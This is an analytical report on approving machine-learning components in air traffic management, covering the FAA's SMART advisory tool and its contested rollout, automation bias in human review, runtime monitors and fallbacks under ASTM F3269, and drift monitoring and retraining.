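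The FAA's defenders reply that nobody yet knows enough to write good general criteria. Wes Ryan, who spent 20 years at the agency and moderated the panel, contrasted "trying to regulate every possibility up front" with "building from concrete examples". EASA's experience gives this view some support. Developers have struggled to meet its general guidance on covering the ODD, and ED-324 is still a draft.

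This is a reasonable defence for the first few projects, provided that later applicants can learn from them. It is weaker for air traffic management. Aircraft manufacturers at least have issue papers, which the FAA can turn into public policy once it has seen enough similar cases. For ground systems, the FAA is both the buyer and the approver, so a supplier of a learned trajectory predictor depends largely on what the agency puts in the contract. The FAA could give suppliers more concrete guidance with fairly little effort by publishing the acceptance criteria and test results for its own first learned components.

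## The case for advisory tools under human review: the FAA's SMART rollout

EASA and the FAA disagree about what evidence a developer should produce for a learned component. Some people in the field think certain components need much less evidence of any kind, because a person checks their output. A tool that only recommends can't delay a flight or issue a clearance. EASA's AI levels partly reflect this reasoning, since tools that only inform or suggest are in Level 1 and need less work on human–machine interaction.

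The argument is easiest to judge when written as a product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{wrong}) \times P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{wrong}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{wrong and accepted})$$

Suppose one recommendation in 100 is wrong, reviewers accept one wrong recommendation in ten, and one accepted error in 1,000 leads to harm. The risk of harm is then one in a million per recommendation, and without the reviewers it would be ten times higher. A provider that relies on human review is therefore making a claim about how often reviewers accept wrong recommendations. It can measure this rate, but in practice people often assume it is low because the reviewers are experienced.

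### What SMART predicts and who checks it

The FAA's Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories system (SMART) is the most prominent current case. On 22 June 2026 the agency awarded a contract to Air Space Intelligence (ASI), a startup that already sold similar software to airlines. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the contract is worth $875 million over 12 years. That sum covers more than SMART. *MODERN SKIES* (Department of Transportation, 2026) describes SMART as an enhancement within a larger product, Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), which will become the main system at the FAA's national Command Center.

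SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, and predicts where demand will exceed capacity. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* says the system finds "potential conflicts before they occur". These are mostly clashes between plans, such as 60 flights scheduled into an airport that can take 45 in that hour. In air traffic management, "conflict" usually means that two aircraft are about to come too close.

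The FAA started with a narrow version of SMART. In June, officials planned a first demonstration in en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above, as Daleo reported in *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*. According to The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*, the initial task was to reschedule flights cancelled by bad weather. Coordinating schedules and routes before departure was to come later. The FAA currently closes weather-affected airspace in large rectangles, even though thunderstorms often leave gaps that aircraft could use. The government also expects SMART to show planners where those gaps will be.

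A recommendation passes through several hands. Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, describes the chain:

1. FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington study the data and write a scheduling recommendation.
2. The Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, passes it to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace.
3. Local managers at each facility decide whether to act on it.

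Controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft. ASI's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, has said that "the AI does the math" and that the human operator decides (Ortutay and Funk, 2026, *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*).

The FAA also says that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in November that SMART has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that process and display traffic for approach and en route controllers. If that is right, a software fault in SMART can't corrupt a controller's display. But the separation doesn't protect against bad advice, because a manager who accepts a poor reroute changes the traffic itself, even if ERAM displays it accurately.

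SMART may also become harder to separate from other systems. The FAA's *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)* gives five years for replacing the current traffic flow system with FMDS, which the department says will use predictive modelling to reroute flights around severe weather. Planners can set SMART aside fairly easily while the old system is still running beside it. This will be harder once SMART is part of the system they use for everything else, and the FAA would then need to revisit any safety argument that relied on the separation.

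### The reported benefit

SMART went live on 21 September for flights at the three main Washington-area airports. On 10 November the FAA extended it to the airspace of all 22 en route centres and announced its first results. Planners had used the system to find new routes for 180 flights, which on average took 10 minutes less and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. Over the 50 days, that is an average of fewer than four flights a day and a total saving of 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons.

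These figures suggest that SMART can find better routes, but they provide very little evidence about safety because they describe only the recommendations that people accepted and that turned out well on average. A safety assessor would want to know how many recommendations reviewers rejected and why, how often the forecasts were wrong, and what happened in the sectors that received the extra traffic, since a reroute can save a flight ten minutes and still push a neighbouring sector over its limit.

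The sample is also far too small for rare events. Suppose all 180 reroutes were completely safe and that each counts as an independent trial. The highest rate of unsafe reroutes that is still consistent with this record, at 95% confidence, is the $p$ that solves

$$(1-p)^{180} = 0.05$$

which gives about 1.7%, or one reroute in 60. Nobody would accept that rate, so the record can't be the main evidence that the true rate is lower.

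Even the savings are hard to interpret without knowing what the FAA compared them with. A flight takes only one route, so its time on the other is an estimate. One of the agency's examples is a flight from Tampa to Dallas that saved 42 minutes, but neither city is near Washington, so it is unclear which flights the trial covered. The 50 days ran from late September to early November, after the main thunderstorm season and before the winter snow, so the trial tested SMART's weather advice in some of the easier months.

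### What the critics asked for

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the controllers' union, told Daleo for *FAA’s Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union* (2026) that it had not taken part in "the design, testing, or implementation" of the system. On launch day, Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, called for the FAA to suspend SMART until controllers' feedback and independent stress tests had shown it to be safe. He also said in *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (2026) that he had heard controllers had received no training on SMART and had been told it could adjust schedules and potentially routes. This report is second-hand, and the claim about adjusting schedules and routes conflicts with the FAA's account that SMART only makes recommendations. But if controllers were told this, some of the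 people at the end of the review chain did not know they were reviewing SMART's output.

Beyer's worries eased somewhat after a conversation with FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford, according to Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*. A week later Beyer nonetheless joined more than two dozen lawmakers in asking the FAA to pause the system. Their letter of 9 October, published by Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026), is the most useful document on the critics' side because its questions follow the FAA's own approval process. The lawmakers asked:

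- whether the FAA had made a formal in-service decision, who made it, when and on what basis;
- whether the Air Traffic Organization or the department's political leadership had set the launch date;
- whether anyone had completed and signed a safety risk management document;
- whether the agency had waived or shortened any review to meet that date;
- which AI models SMART uses, and how they perform in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage.

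They also asked what weight staff should give a recommendation, whether a controller can override one after local managers have accepted it, and whether the FAA records overrides. The answers would bear directly on the middle term of the risk equation.

On 13 October, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review SMART. Johnsson (2026), in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool*, quotes their fear that it could "hallucinate safety-critical information". This criticism is weaker than the others, because hallucination usually means that a generative model has invented something. Officials describe SMART as predictive analytics, and Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI". An ordinary wrong forecast is the more likely failure, though the FAA could settle the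 matter by naming the models.

The lawmakers understood the Washington launch to be the start of a 90-day evaluation, with national deployment to follow. That evaluation would have run until about 20 December, but the FAA expanded SMART on day 50. The announcement contained no answers to the questions about testing and training. The usual good reason to end a trial early is that its results have met a criterion set in advance. The lawmakers had asked what the criteria were. Without them, an outsider can't tell whether the trial succeeded early or the agency abandoned it.

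The second letter, on 24 November, came from 24 House Democrats. They asked for the validation data and wanted to know what would keep air traffic control running if SMART failed. According to Ryan, they also raised reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of deployment. If those reports are true, they weaken the argument for human review, because it depends on staff who feel free to say that the tool is wrong. The lawmakers set a deadline of 30 November. The FAA declined to comment and said it would reply to them directly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. No reply seems to have become public by early December.

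None of this shows that SMART is unsafe, and the agency may well have a sound safety risk document. ASI's software was also in commercial use before the contract, which makes the three months between award and launch less alarming, although an airline choosing routes for its own flights is a different use from a government balancing everyone's. The critics' stronger point is that people outside the agency have no way to check. The airlines' trade association praised SMART in June, but the October letter cites industry officials who thought it was not ready to transform flight operations immediately.

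### Federal duties for high-impact AI

The lawmakers also made a legal argument. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, governs how federal agencies use AI. It imposes extra duties on *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as people's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that certain categories of AI are high-impact, and one of these includes "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit".

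An agency that uses high-impact AI must test it before deployment in conditions that resemble real use. It must also write an impact assessment and get it independently reviewed, train operators, monitor the system in service, provide human oversight, and seek feedback from users. An agency that can't meet these requirements and has no waiver must stop using the AI. Agencies had a year to comply, and that deadline passed about five months before SMART launched.

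The FAA could argue that SMART falls outside the category because it doesn't control anything. Representative Ocasio-Cortez and the other signatories anticipated this argument and asked for the written determination that such a conclusion requires. Whether SMART belongs in the category depends on how managers use it. It is one input among several if they weigh each recommendation against other information and often decline it. But if they accept nearly every recommendation, its output looks a lot like the principal basis for their decisions, regardless of how the procedure manual describes it.

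Most of the required work would probably overlap with the FAA's safety process, since both involve testing, documentation and monitoring. The independent review and user feedback would add the most, given the union's complaint.

### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the expansion, the FAA halted departures across the country for more than four hours. More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air then, and at least 827 flights had diverted by early evening. Many people suspected SMART, but Duffy said there was "no possible way" it could have been responsible (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). Officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in the FAA's ageing telecommunications network. The FAA later ruled SMART out in a published set of answers, and ASI also denied any link.

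The finding is plausible because the failure affected radar data and radio communications, which SMART does not supply, and newer digital equipment kept working while older equipment had trouble. Duffy made his statement on the evening of the failure, while the underlying cause was still under investigation, so he based it on how the systems connect. The ground stop is still poor evidence against SMART, though it isn't evidence in its favour either. It makes the lawmakers' question about outages more pressing, since planners may come to depend on SMART during this kind of disruption.

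### How well people check automated advice

Researchers have long tested human review in experiments, and the results are not very encouraging. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of looking at the evidence. It produces omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows automated advice that other available information contradicts.

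*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested how people respond when an automated aid misses an event or gives a wrong instruction. Students flew a simple simulated mission while watching a set of gauges. Half had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention and told them what to do. The experimenters told everyone that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. The aid failed to announce six events. Participants with the aid responded correctly to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for participants without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which participants followed about 65% of the time.

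These were students, and a flow manager has years of training, but Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions do not prevent it. The October letter cites their review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010).

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman had experienced, active en route controllers handle simulated traffic with and without an aid that pointed out coming conflicts. When the aid worked, the controllers did better and reported less mental workload. When it missed a conflict, they were less likely to detect that conflict than controllers without the aid. Both results matter for approval because an advisory tool can improve safety on average and still make its own failures harder to catch.

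The best evidence on the other side comes from real operations. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice et al., 2009) analysed 495 conflict alerts at five US en route centres and found that about 45% were false. It found no sign that false alerts made controllers miss true ones or respond to them late. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. They were keeping their own picture of the traffic and using the alert as a backup, as the argument for human review requires.

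It is unclear which of these situations SMART resembles. Its reviewers usually have minutes or hours, whereas the people in the experiments had seconds, and the extra time should help. But the students could check the aid by looking at a gauge, while a planner at noon cannot directly check a forecast of traffic at five o'clock. The planner can compare SMART's forecast with the older flow system, the weather office and experience of similar days. If the screen shows only SMART's own picture of 200 data streams, the planner is mostly checking that the recommendation agrees with the forecast that produced it.

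Several reviewers may catch few more errors than one. If three people in a chain each miss one error in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one error in 1,000 gets through. If all three look at the same forecast and each assumes that the others have checked it, the figure could be close to one in ten. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) examined a version of this problem by comparing two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss what the automation missed (omission errors) and to follow it when it was wrong (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

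Reviewers check better tools less carefully, which offsets part of the improvement. In the earlier example, one recommendation in 100 is wrong and reviewers accept a tenth of the wrong ones, so one recommendation in 1,000 is an accepted error. If the developer improves the tool until only one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, but reviewers relax and accept half of the errors, accepted errors fall to one in 2,000. That is only a twofold improvement, although the tool makes a tenth as many errors. A provider that measured its reviewers' acceptance rate during the first months would also be using an outdated figure.

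*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) describes another experiment, in which participants made fewer of these errors when they were held accountable for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. A facility could therefore require managers to record a reason for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting one. Recording reasons would take time, though, and the union has warned for more than a decade that there are too few controllers.

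### How bad advice could still cause harm

A wrong recommendation from SMART would have to get past a controller, the conflict alert and the onboard collision avoidance equipment before two aircraft could collide, so it makes sense to require less assurance for SMART than for a tool that proposes headings to a controller. But a flow tool can weaken those defences by changing how much traffic the controller has to handle.

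The simplest case is a forecast that is too low. Suppose a sector can safely take 15 flights at once, SMART predicts 14, and 20 arrive. SMART recommends nothing, so the reviewers in Washington, Warrenton and the local facility have nothing to review. Reviewers can catch a bad recommendation, but not a missing one unless somebody also makes an independent forecast. The controller discovers the error when the flights call in, and then has to hold, slow or turn aircraft in a sector that is already too busy.

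Weather gaps could cause a similar problem. If SMART forecasts that a corridor between two storms will stay open until 17:00, managers may send 20 flights through it. If the storms close it at 16:30, the last few crews will all ask for a different route within minutes, on the same frequency and with bad weather on both sides. The FAA's large rectangles waste a lot of airspace, but some of that airspace serves as a margin for wrong forecasts. Using the gaps may still be right if someone has measured how often the forecasts fail and how much warning controllers get.

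With a national tool, one error can also affect many centres at once. A planner who misreads a weather chart affects one centre, but a stale weather feed in SMART could mislead planners for all 22, and the Command Center has powerful means of acting on the mistake. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control System Command Center (ATCSCC)* lists reroutes, ground delay programmes and ground stops among its measures. Needless ground delay is expensive but safe. Reroutes that all send traffic towards the same few sectors are more worrying, especially if each facility sees only its own part of the plan.

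Mike O'Donnell, a former senior FAA official, told Ortutay and Funk that there must be "a way to verify and validate" what SMART is doing. The most direct way to test the reviewers is to plant errors. The FAA could run past traffic days in a simulator, insert wrong recommendations among the correct ones, leave out some warnings that SMART should have given, and count how many of each the reviewers catch. The test needs a fairly large number of planted errors. If reviewers accept three of ten, the true acceptance rate could be from about 7% to 65%. If they accept 30 of 100, the range narrows to about 21% to 40%, which is precise enough to use in a safety assessment.

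A log of accepted and rejected recommendations can't replace this test, though it would take fewer resources and the lawmakers were right to ask for one. If managers accept 98% of SMART's recommendations, either the advice is excellent or they have stopped checking it, and the log would look the same in both cases.

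## The case for runtime monitors and fallbacks

Human reviewers miss some errors, and may miss a larger share as a tool improves. Software can do the checking instead. A *runtime monitor* is a separate function that checks a learned component's inputs or outputs during operation and can reject them. A *fallback* is the simpler function or human procedure that takes over after a rejection. Engineers can write both by conventional methods and assure them under existing standards such as ED-109A.

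Runtime monitors are attractive because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A conflict-resolution adviser for a sector with 12 aircraft has to choose among thousands of combinations of headings, speeds and levels. Checking that the chosen combination keeps the aircraft apart means comparing 66 pairs, and an engineer can trace every line of that check to a written requirement. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) uses the same reasoning to argue that the learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture keeps that behaviour from affecting safety. If that is right, a provider doesn't need to explain the network or even know what data the vendor used to train it.

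### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

The idea comes from control engineering. In 1998, Seto and colleagues proposed the *Simplex architecture*, in which a simple, well-verified controller protects the system from a complex one that performs better but is harder to trust. Lui Sha, who used it in aerospace in 2001, called this "using simplicity to control complexity". This history comes from *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard that now describes the method.

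The standards body ASTM International first published F3269 in 2017, for drones. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also suit aviation ground systems. In one of its examples, already in service on US Air Force F-16s, the pilot is the unassured function. Software monitors the aircraft's path and, if a crash into the ground is imminent, takes control from the pilot and pulls up.

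In a control room, the same architecture could contain a learned conflict-resolution adviser as follows:

1. **Input check.** An *input manager* rejects impossible values and compares data that should agree. If a track jumps eight nautical miles in 30 seconds, which would require a speed of 960 knots, it marks the track as invalid.
2. **Proposal.** The learned adviser, which F3269 would call the *complex function*, proposes a heading.
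3. **Output check.** A *safety monitor* projects the traffic forward with the new heading and looks for any pair of aircraft that would come too close.
4. **Switching.** A switch passes on either the adviser's proposal or the fallback's, and never both.
5. **Fallback.** A *recovery function* supplies the alternative. It could be a hand-written resolver, or the controller could solve the conflict unaided, since ASTM allows a person to fill this role.

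The monitor, switch and fallback have to meet the assurance level that the contained function would otherwise need. If a wrong heading calls for AL2, all three have to meet AL2.

Timing is part of the design. F3269 separates the *predefined bounds*, which the system must never cross, from the *trigger threshold* at which the monitor switches. Suppose two aircraft fly head-on at the same level, each at 480 knots, and the bound is five nautical miles. If the fallback turns one of them by 30 degrees when they are $d$ miles apart, they will pass at a distance of $d \sin 15^\circ$. The turn therefore has to take effect at a distance of at least

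$$d = \frac{5}{\sin 15^\circ} \approx 19.3 \text{ nautical miles}$$

If the controller and pilot need 45 seconds to read the new advice, pass it by radio and make the turn, the aircraft close by another 12 miles in that time. The monitor therefore has to act when they are still about 31 miles apart, almost two minutes before they would meet, and even a correct alert at 25 miles would come too late.

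The designer also has to work out where the protection applies. ASTM defines *coverage* as the conditions in which at least one monitor and at least one recovery function both work:

$$D_{\text{covered}} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{\text{fallback},\,i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{\text{monitor},\,j}\Big)$$

Suppose the output check works for any number of aircraft, but the fallback is a controller who can safely handle at most 15. The adviser is then covered only up to 15 aircraft, although a provider would probably most want to use it above that number. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the designer must close such a gap with a new monitor or fallback, or prohibit operation in those conditions.

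### What EASA and the FAA say

In the second issue of its concept paper, EASA expects applicants to handle inputs outside the operational design domain (ODD) with some combination of three measures. A monitor can detect these inputs, other functions can keep the component behaving as intended, and further functions can keep the whole system safe if conditions fall outside the system's own operational domain, which is usually wider than the ODD. The system can't perform its task outside that wider domain, so EASA expects alerts and procedures for this case. It also wants the system to check that outputs stay within their performance limits and to give a confidence level for each one.

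EASA notes that checking ODD limits can be fairly simple for tabular data but much harder for images and language. The climb predictor needs little more than a few checks on height, aircraft type, temperature and forecast age. A speech recogniser may need statistical detectors for out-of-distribution inputs, which make errors of their own. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, also list a check that operating conditions match the training distribution, which simple limits can't provide.

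It is less clear how far a monitor can reduce the work on the learned component. EASA's concept paper initially excludes components containing any item at AL1 to AL3, or at SWAL1 or SWAL2, and allows no reduction in assurance level for items within a learned component. Putting two networks that check each other inside one component therefore doesn't lower the assurance level of either. A conventional monitor outside the component might lower the level required, because the provider rules take defences in the architecture into account when setting it. The later draft specifications reportedly extend to AL2, so EASA may already be relaxing the limit.

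The FAA treats runtime assurance as a research topic. It asks whether the designers built the evaluation model correctly, how confident anyone can be that the backup is safe, and why the backup isn't the primary system if it guarantees safe performance.

Falling back to an older system works well when the learned component exists for efficiency. A learned climb predictor, for example, saves fuel by allowing smaller buffers between aircraft. If the planner has to return to the old predictor for an hour, it can stay safe by leaving larger buffers and the aircraft burn more fuel. Falling back works less well for a learned tool that detects conflicts its predecessor would miss, because the safety benefit is lost. A centre would do better to run the old and new detectors side by side and alert the controller when either finds a conflict, although this produces more false alerts.

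### Checks available in a control room

Several checks could use data that control centres already hold. The table gives possible designs for different learned components.

| Learned component | Input check | Output check | Fallback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trajectory predictor | Height, aircraft type and forecast age are within the ODD | Speed and climb rate are possible for the aircraft type | The old predictor |
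| Conflict-resolution adviser | Surveillance is working and traffic is within limits | No pair loses separation in the projected traffic | A hand-written resolver or the controller |
| Arrival sequencer | Runway direction and wind are within the ODD | Each pair has the required runway and wake spacing | First come, first served |
| Speech recogniser | The callsign belongs to a flight in the sector | The cleared level matches the level the pilot has selected | The controller types the entry |
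| Congestion forecaster | Schedule and weather feeds are current | The forecast is close to a count of filed flight plans | The flight-plan count |

An operational design domain (ODD) check rejects unsuitable flights before the model runs, so it can't detect a bad answer to an acceptable input. Checking the output against physical limits catches only absurd answers. A separation check is stronger because the separation minimum is a written safety requirement. However, it has to project where the aircraft will go, and if it uses the learned trajectory predictor being monitored, it will share that predictor's errors.

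A better check compares the speech recogniser's output with the level that the pilot has selected on the autopilot, which many airliners transmit. The comparison uses neither the audio nor the recogniser's model. If the recogniser enters 280 in the flight data and the aircraft transmits 260, either the recogniser or the pilot has the wrong level, and the controller needs to know in both cases.

Short-term conflict alert is a ground-based safety net that projects aircraft tracks, typically up to about two minutes ahead, and warns the controller when two aircraft are about to lose separation. It works the same way whether the cause is a learned adviser, a pilot or the controller. That independence is valuable, but the alert comes late. In the head-on example, recovery had to start almost two minutes before the aircraft would meet, so even a full two-minute warning would leave only a couple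 of seconds to spare. The alert also gives no solution, so the controller has to find one.

A provider also has to avoid counting the same protection twice. If its safety argument already relies on conflict alert to catch controllers' mistakes, it can't count the alert as extra protection against the adviser's mistakes. Building a new alert into the adviser could also bring the whole product into the certificate class. Keeping the new alert as separate equipment might avoid this.

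### Published designs and results

Published tests of a monitor around a learned conflict resolver, trajectory predictor or sequencer are hard to find. The closest aviation example is a neural-network version of the airborne collision avoidance system ACAS Xu that falls back on the original lookup table. For ground systems, recent papers describe parts a provider could use to build the architecture.

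The planning agent in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) simulates every candidate instruction before issuing it, allowing for uncertainty in factors such as aircraft speed. It looks for conflict-free trajectories across the whole sector, since solving conflicts one pair at a time can create new ones. Predefined GPS-guided routes limit the choices enough to make the search feasible in real time. A provider could use the same kind of simulation to check a learned adviser's output. The check would be only as reliable as the simulator, which is the concern behind the FAA's question about the evaluation model.

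*Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) offers a possible fallback. Its conflict resolver tries types of advice in a fixed order, using optimisation with a one-second limit. In one test, an aircraft needed an unplanned landing path that conflicted with other traffic. The resolver found no workable change of speed or altitude in time, so it lengthened the path with an S-turn. The process took 2.6 seconds, including communication in both directions. For another aircraft, the resolver could find only a diversion within the limit. A fallback therefore needs an answer of last resort, because the search may reach its time limit before finding a good solution.

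The most detailed results come from a monitor that checks whether pilots followed their instructions, described in *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026). It turns radio exchanges into events and combines them with surveillance and onboard data. The monitor's logic gave the expected verdict in all 1,495 synthetic situations. It also found the deviations that investigators had documented in two past accidents.

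On real traffic, the complete system scored an F1 of 0.85 against violations marked by human annotators. F1 combines *precision* $P$, the share of alarms that are correct, with *recall* $R$, the share of violations found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If precision and recall were equal, the system would miss 15% of violations, and 15% of its alarms would be false. The contrast with the synthetic tests suggests that the rules were fine and that most errors came from turning messy audio and tracks into events. A monitor for a speech recogniser would have the same problem if it had to interpret the same audio.

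### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose a learned component fails unsafely once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses 1% of those failures. If the misses are independent of what caused the failure, and the fallback always works, the combined rate is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{100{,}000} \text{ per hour}$$

This hundredfold improvement makes a monitor look like a bargain. But suppose a tenth of the failures have a cause that also disables the monitor. A stale wind feed, for example, could mislead both the learned predictor and the software that checks its output. The monitor misses all of those failures and 1% of the rest:

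$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \big(0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01\big) = 0.000109 \text{ per hour}$$

That is about 1.1 failures in 10,000 hours, or 11 times the independent figure. Making the monitor ten times better at catching ordinary failures would only lower the rate to 1.01, while cutting the shared-cause fraction from 10% to 1% would lower it to about 0.2. A provider would therefore reduce failures more by adding a second source of wind data than by improving the check on the first.

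The fallback can also fail. If it fails once in every 100 times it takes over, it adds almost one more failure per 100,000 hours, which roughly doubles the failure rate in the independent case.

The monitor would have to catch about 300 independent failures in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses no more than 1%. At one failure per 1,000 hours, this would take about 300,000 hours. A centre with 30 sectors open day and night could collect that many sector-hours in about 14 months by running the component without showing its output to controllers. Inserting artificial faults would be faster, but engineers can insert only the faults they think of, so these tests would leave out any shared cause they had overlooked.

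EASA notes that traditional safety assessments don't normally assign a failure rate to software. Assessors instead treat development errors as a possible common cause of failures, use the architecture to limit the effects, and examine what the parts share in a *common mode analysis*. For a learned component, however, EASA wants measured probabilities for each relevant failure mode. The calculation therefore needs a measured failure rate for the network and a miss rate for the monitor, which the monitor's conventional assurance doesn't supply.

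### Unsafe outputs, workload and switching

A monitor needs its own specification of an unsafe output. Air traffic management has an advantage over many fields because its separation and wake-spacing minima are already written down. But no rule defines whether a predicted landing time of 14:32 is unsafe. A monitor can compare it with the old predictor's time, but if that is 14:35, the difference doesn't show which one is wrong. Rejecting every large disagreement would also discard the cases in which the learned predictor is most useful. The input check has a similar problem, because it depends on a well-defined ODD. The centre could reasonably monitor the hazard at a later stage instead, by letting the predicted time vary and checking the spacing that controllers create from it, although some of the planning benefit may be lost by then.

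Another objection is that falling back can overload controllers. A drone can end its flight when a monitor detects a problem, and Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo aircraft that does this to stay away from populated areas, but a control centre can't stop the traffic. Suppose controllers with a learned adviser handle 18 aircraft in a sector that would otherwise be limited to 15. If thunderstorms push conditions outside the ODD, the adviser stops while pilots are asking for new routes, and the controller has three aircraft too many. Limiting the sector to 15 at all times solves the problem but gives up the extra capacity. It may be better to reduce the inflow when storms are forecast, before the monitor trips, and to have controllers practise the changeover in a simulator.

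Frequent switching, or *chattering*, also causes problems. If an arrival's predicted time hovers around the monitor's limit, the aircraft could move from ninth to twelfth in the sequence and back again several times in a few minutes. ASTM tells designers to prevent this and to avoid harmful jumps when the source changes. Designers usually set different limits for leaving the learned predictor and returning to it. The system might drop the learned predictor when it differs from the old one by three minutes, and restore it only after the difference has stayed below one minute for ten minutes. This makes the sequence steadier, but controllers spend longer with the less accurate predictor.

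False alarms can outnumber real ones even with a good monitor. If an adviser makes 20 proposals an hour and genuinely fails once in 1,000 hours, a monitor that wrongly rejects one proposal in 1,000 will produce 20 false alarms for each real failure. These may be harmless if the fallback's advice is nearly as good, but if each rejection makes the controller start again, people will soon want to turn the monitor off. ASTM asks designers to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance.

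ASTM also warns against using runtime assurance as a substitute for designing the complex function well. If that function fails ten times as often, the combined system also fails ten times as often.

### Monitoring over months of service

A runtime monitor checks one flight or one proposal at a time, but some problems appear only over weeks. One is *drift*, the gradual departure of live data from the development data. EASA wants the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD in both range and distribution, and a single flight can't show a change in distribution.

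One common measure, the population stability index, comes from credit scoring. If $p_i$ is the share of training flights in category $i$ and $q_i$ is the share this month, then

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose 60% of the training flights landed towards the west and 40% towards the east, and an unusual month of easterly winds changes this to 30% and 70%. The population stability index is then 0.38, above the 0.25 that analysts often treat as a large shift. The arrival predictor may still work well, because it learned from thousands of landings in each direction. Conversely, if a taxiway closes and the model's inputs don't show it, the index may stay near zero while the predictions get worse.

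Measuring the errors directly is better when the true value is known soon after the prediction. An airport with 250,000 arrivals a year has about 4,800 a week. If the requirement allows 5% of predictions to be wrong by more than 30 seconds, a predictor that just meets it will make about 240 such errors a week, give or take 30 if the errors are independent. Errors tend to cluster among flights on the same afternoon, so the normal range will be wider, but 400 errors in a week would be enough to justify an investigation.

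This method doesn't work for a conflict-resolution adviser, because nobody sees what would have happened without the instruction. The centre can instead track how often the monitor rejects the advice and how often controllers change it. If rejections rise from one every 50 hours to one every ten hours, something has changed in the traffic, the data feeds or the adviser. A steady rejection rate is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because whatever makes the adviser fail could also stop the monitor from detecting the failure.

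EASA wants records of the monitor's results that support investigations, show the nature, time and severity of each deviation, and allow the study of longer trends. For air traffic service providers, this work is part of the safety performance monitoring they already do. In its 2026 paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA also suggests asking applicants how they will detect and manage data drift, incidents and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

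Incident reporting catches cases that the automatic measures miss, but only if staff recognise them as incidents. In the EU, controllers must report events such as a loss of separation or seriously misleading information from a ground system. A wrong heading that the monitor blocked may not seem worth a report, although it could be the first sign of a pattern. The provider could log every blocked output automatically and ask controllers to report bad outputs that the monitor missed, including those they corrected easily.

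### When a retrained model needs approval

Drift eventually leads a provider to retrain the model. Containment could make this easier, and Seto and colleagues originally presented Simplex as a way to upgrade running control systems safely. One aim of the 2021 edition of F3269 is to let developers upgrade the complex function after initial approval with few changes to that approval.

Whether the safety argument still holds after a model update depends on how the provider justified the monitor. If the monitor blocks every instruction that would break the separation minimum, the argument applies to any adviser placed behind it, and the provider mainly has to check that the new version doesn't trigger the fallback too often. If the provider only measured the monitor's miss rate on the old model's failures, that rate may not apply to the new model.

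Suppose retraining halves the component's failures to one in 2,000 hours, mostly by removing absurd outputs that the monitor caught easily. The remaining failures look plausible, and the monitor misses 30% of them. The combined system now fails 1.5 times in 10,000 hours, 15 times the previous rate of 0.1, even though the model has improved.

In Europe, a retrained model goes through the usual process for changes to the functional system, and retraining a model in certified equipment may also count as a major design change. The FAA wants each new version of an airborne model assured by methods that are "sufficient and proportional" to the revision. Neither EASA nor the FAA has set a numerical threshold for how much a model's behaviour may change before it needs a full reassessment.

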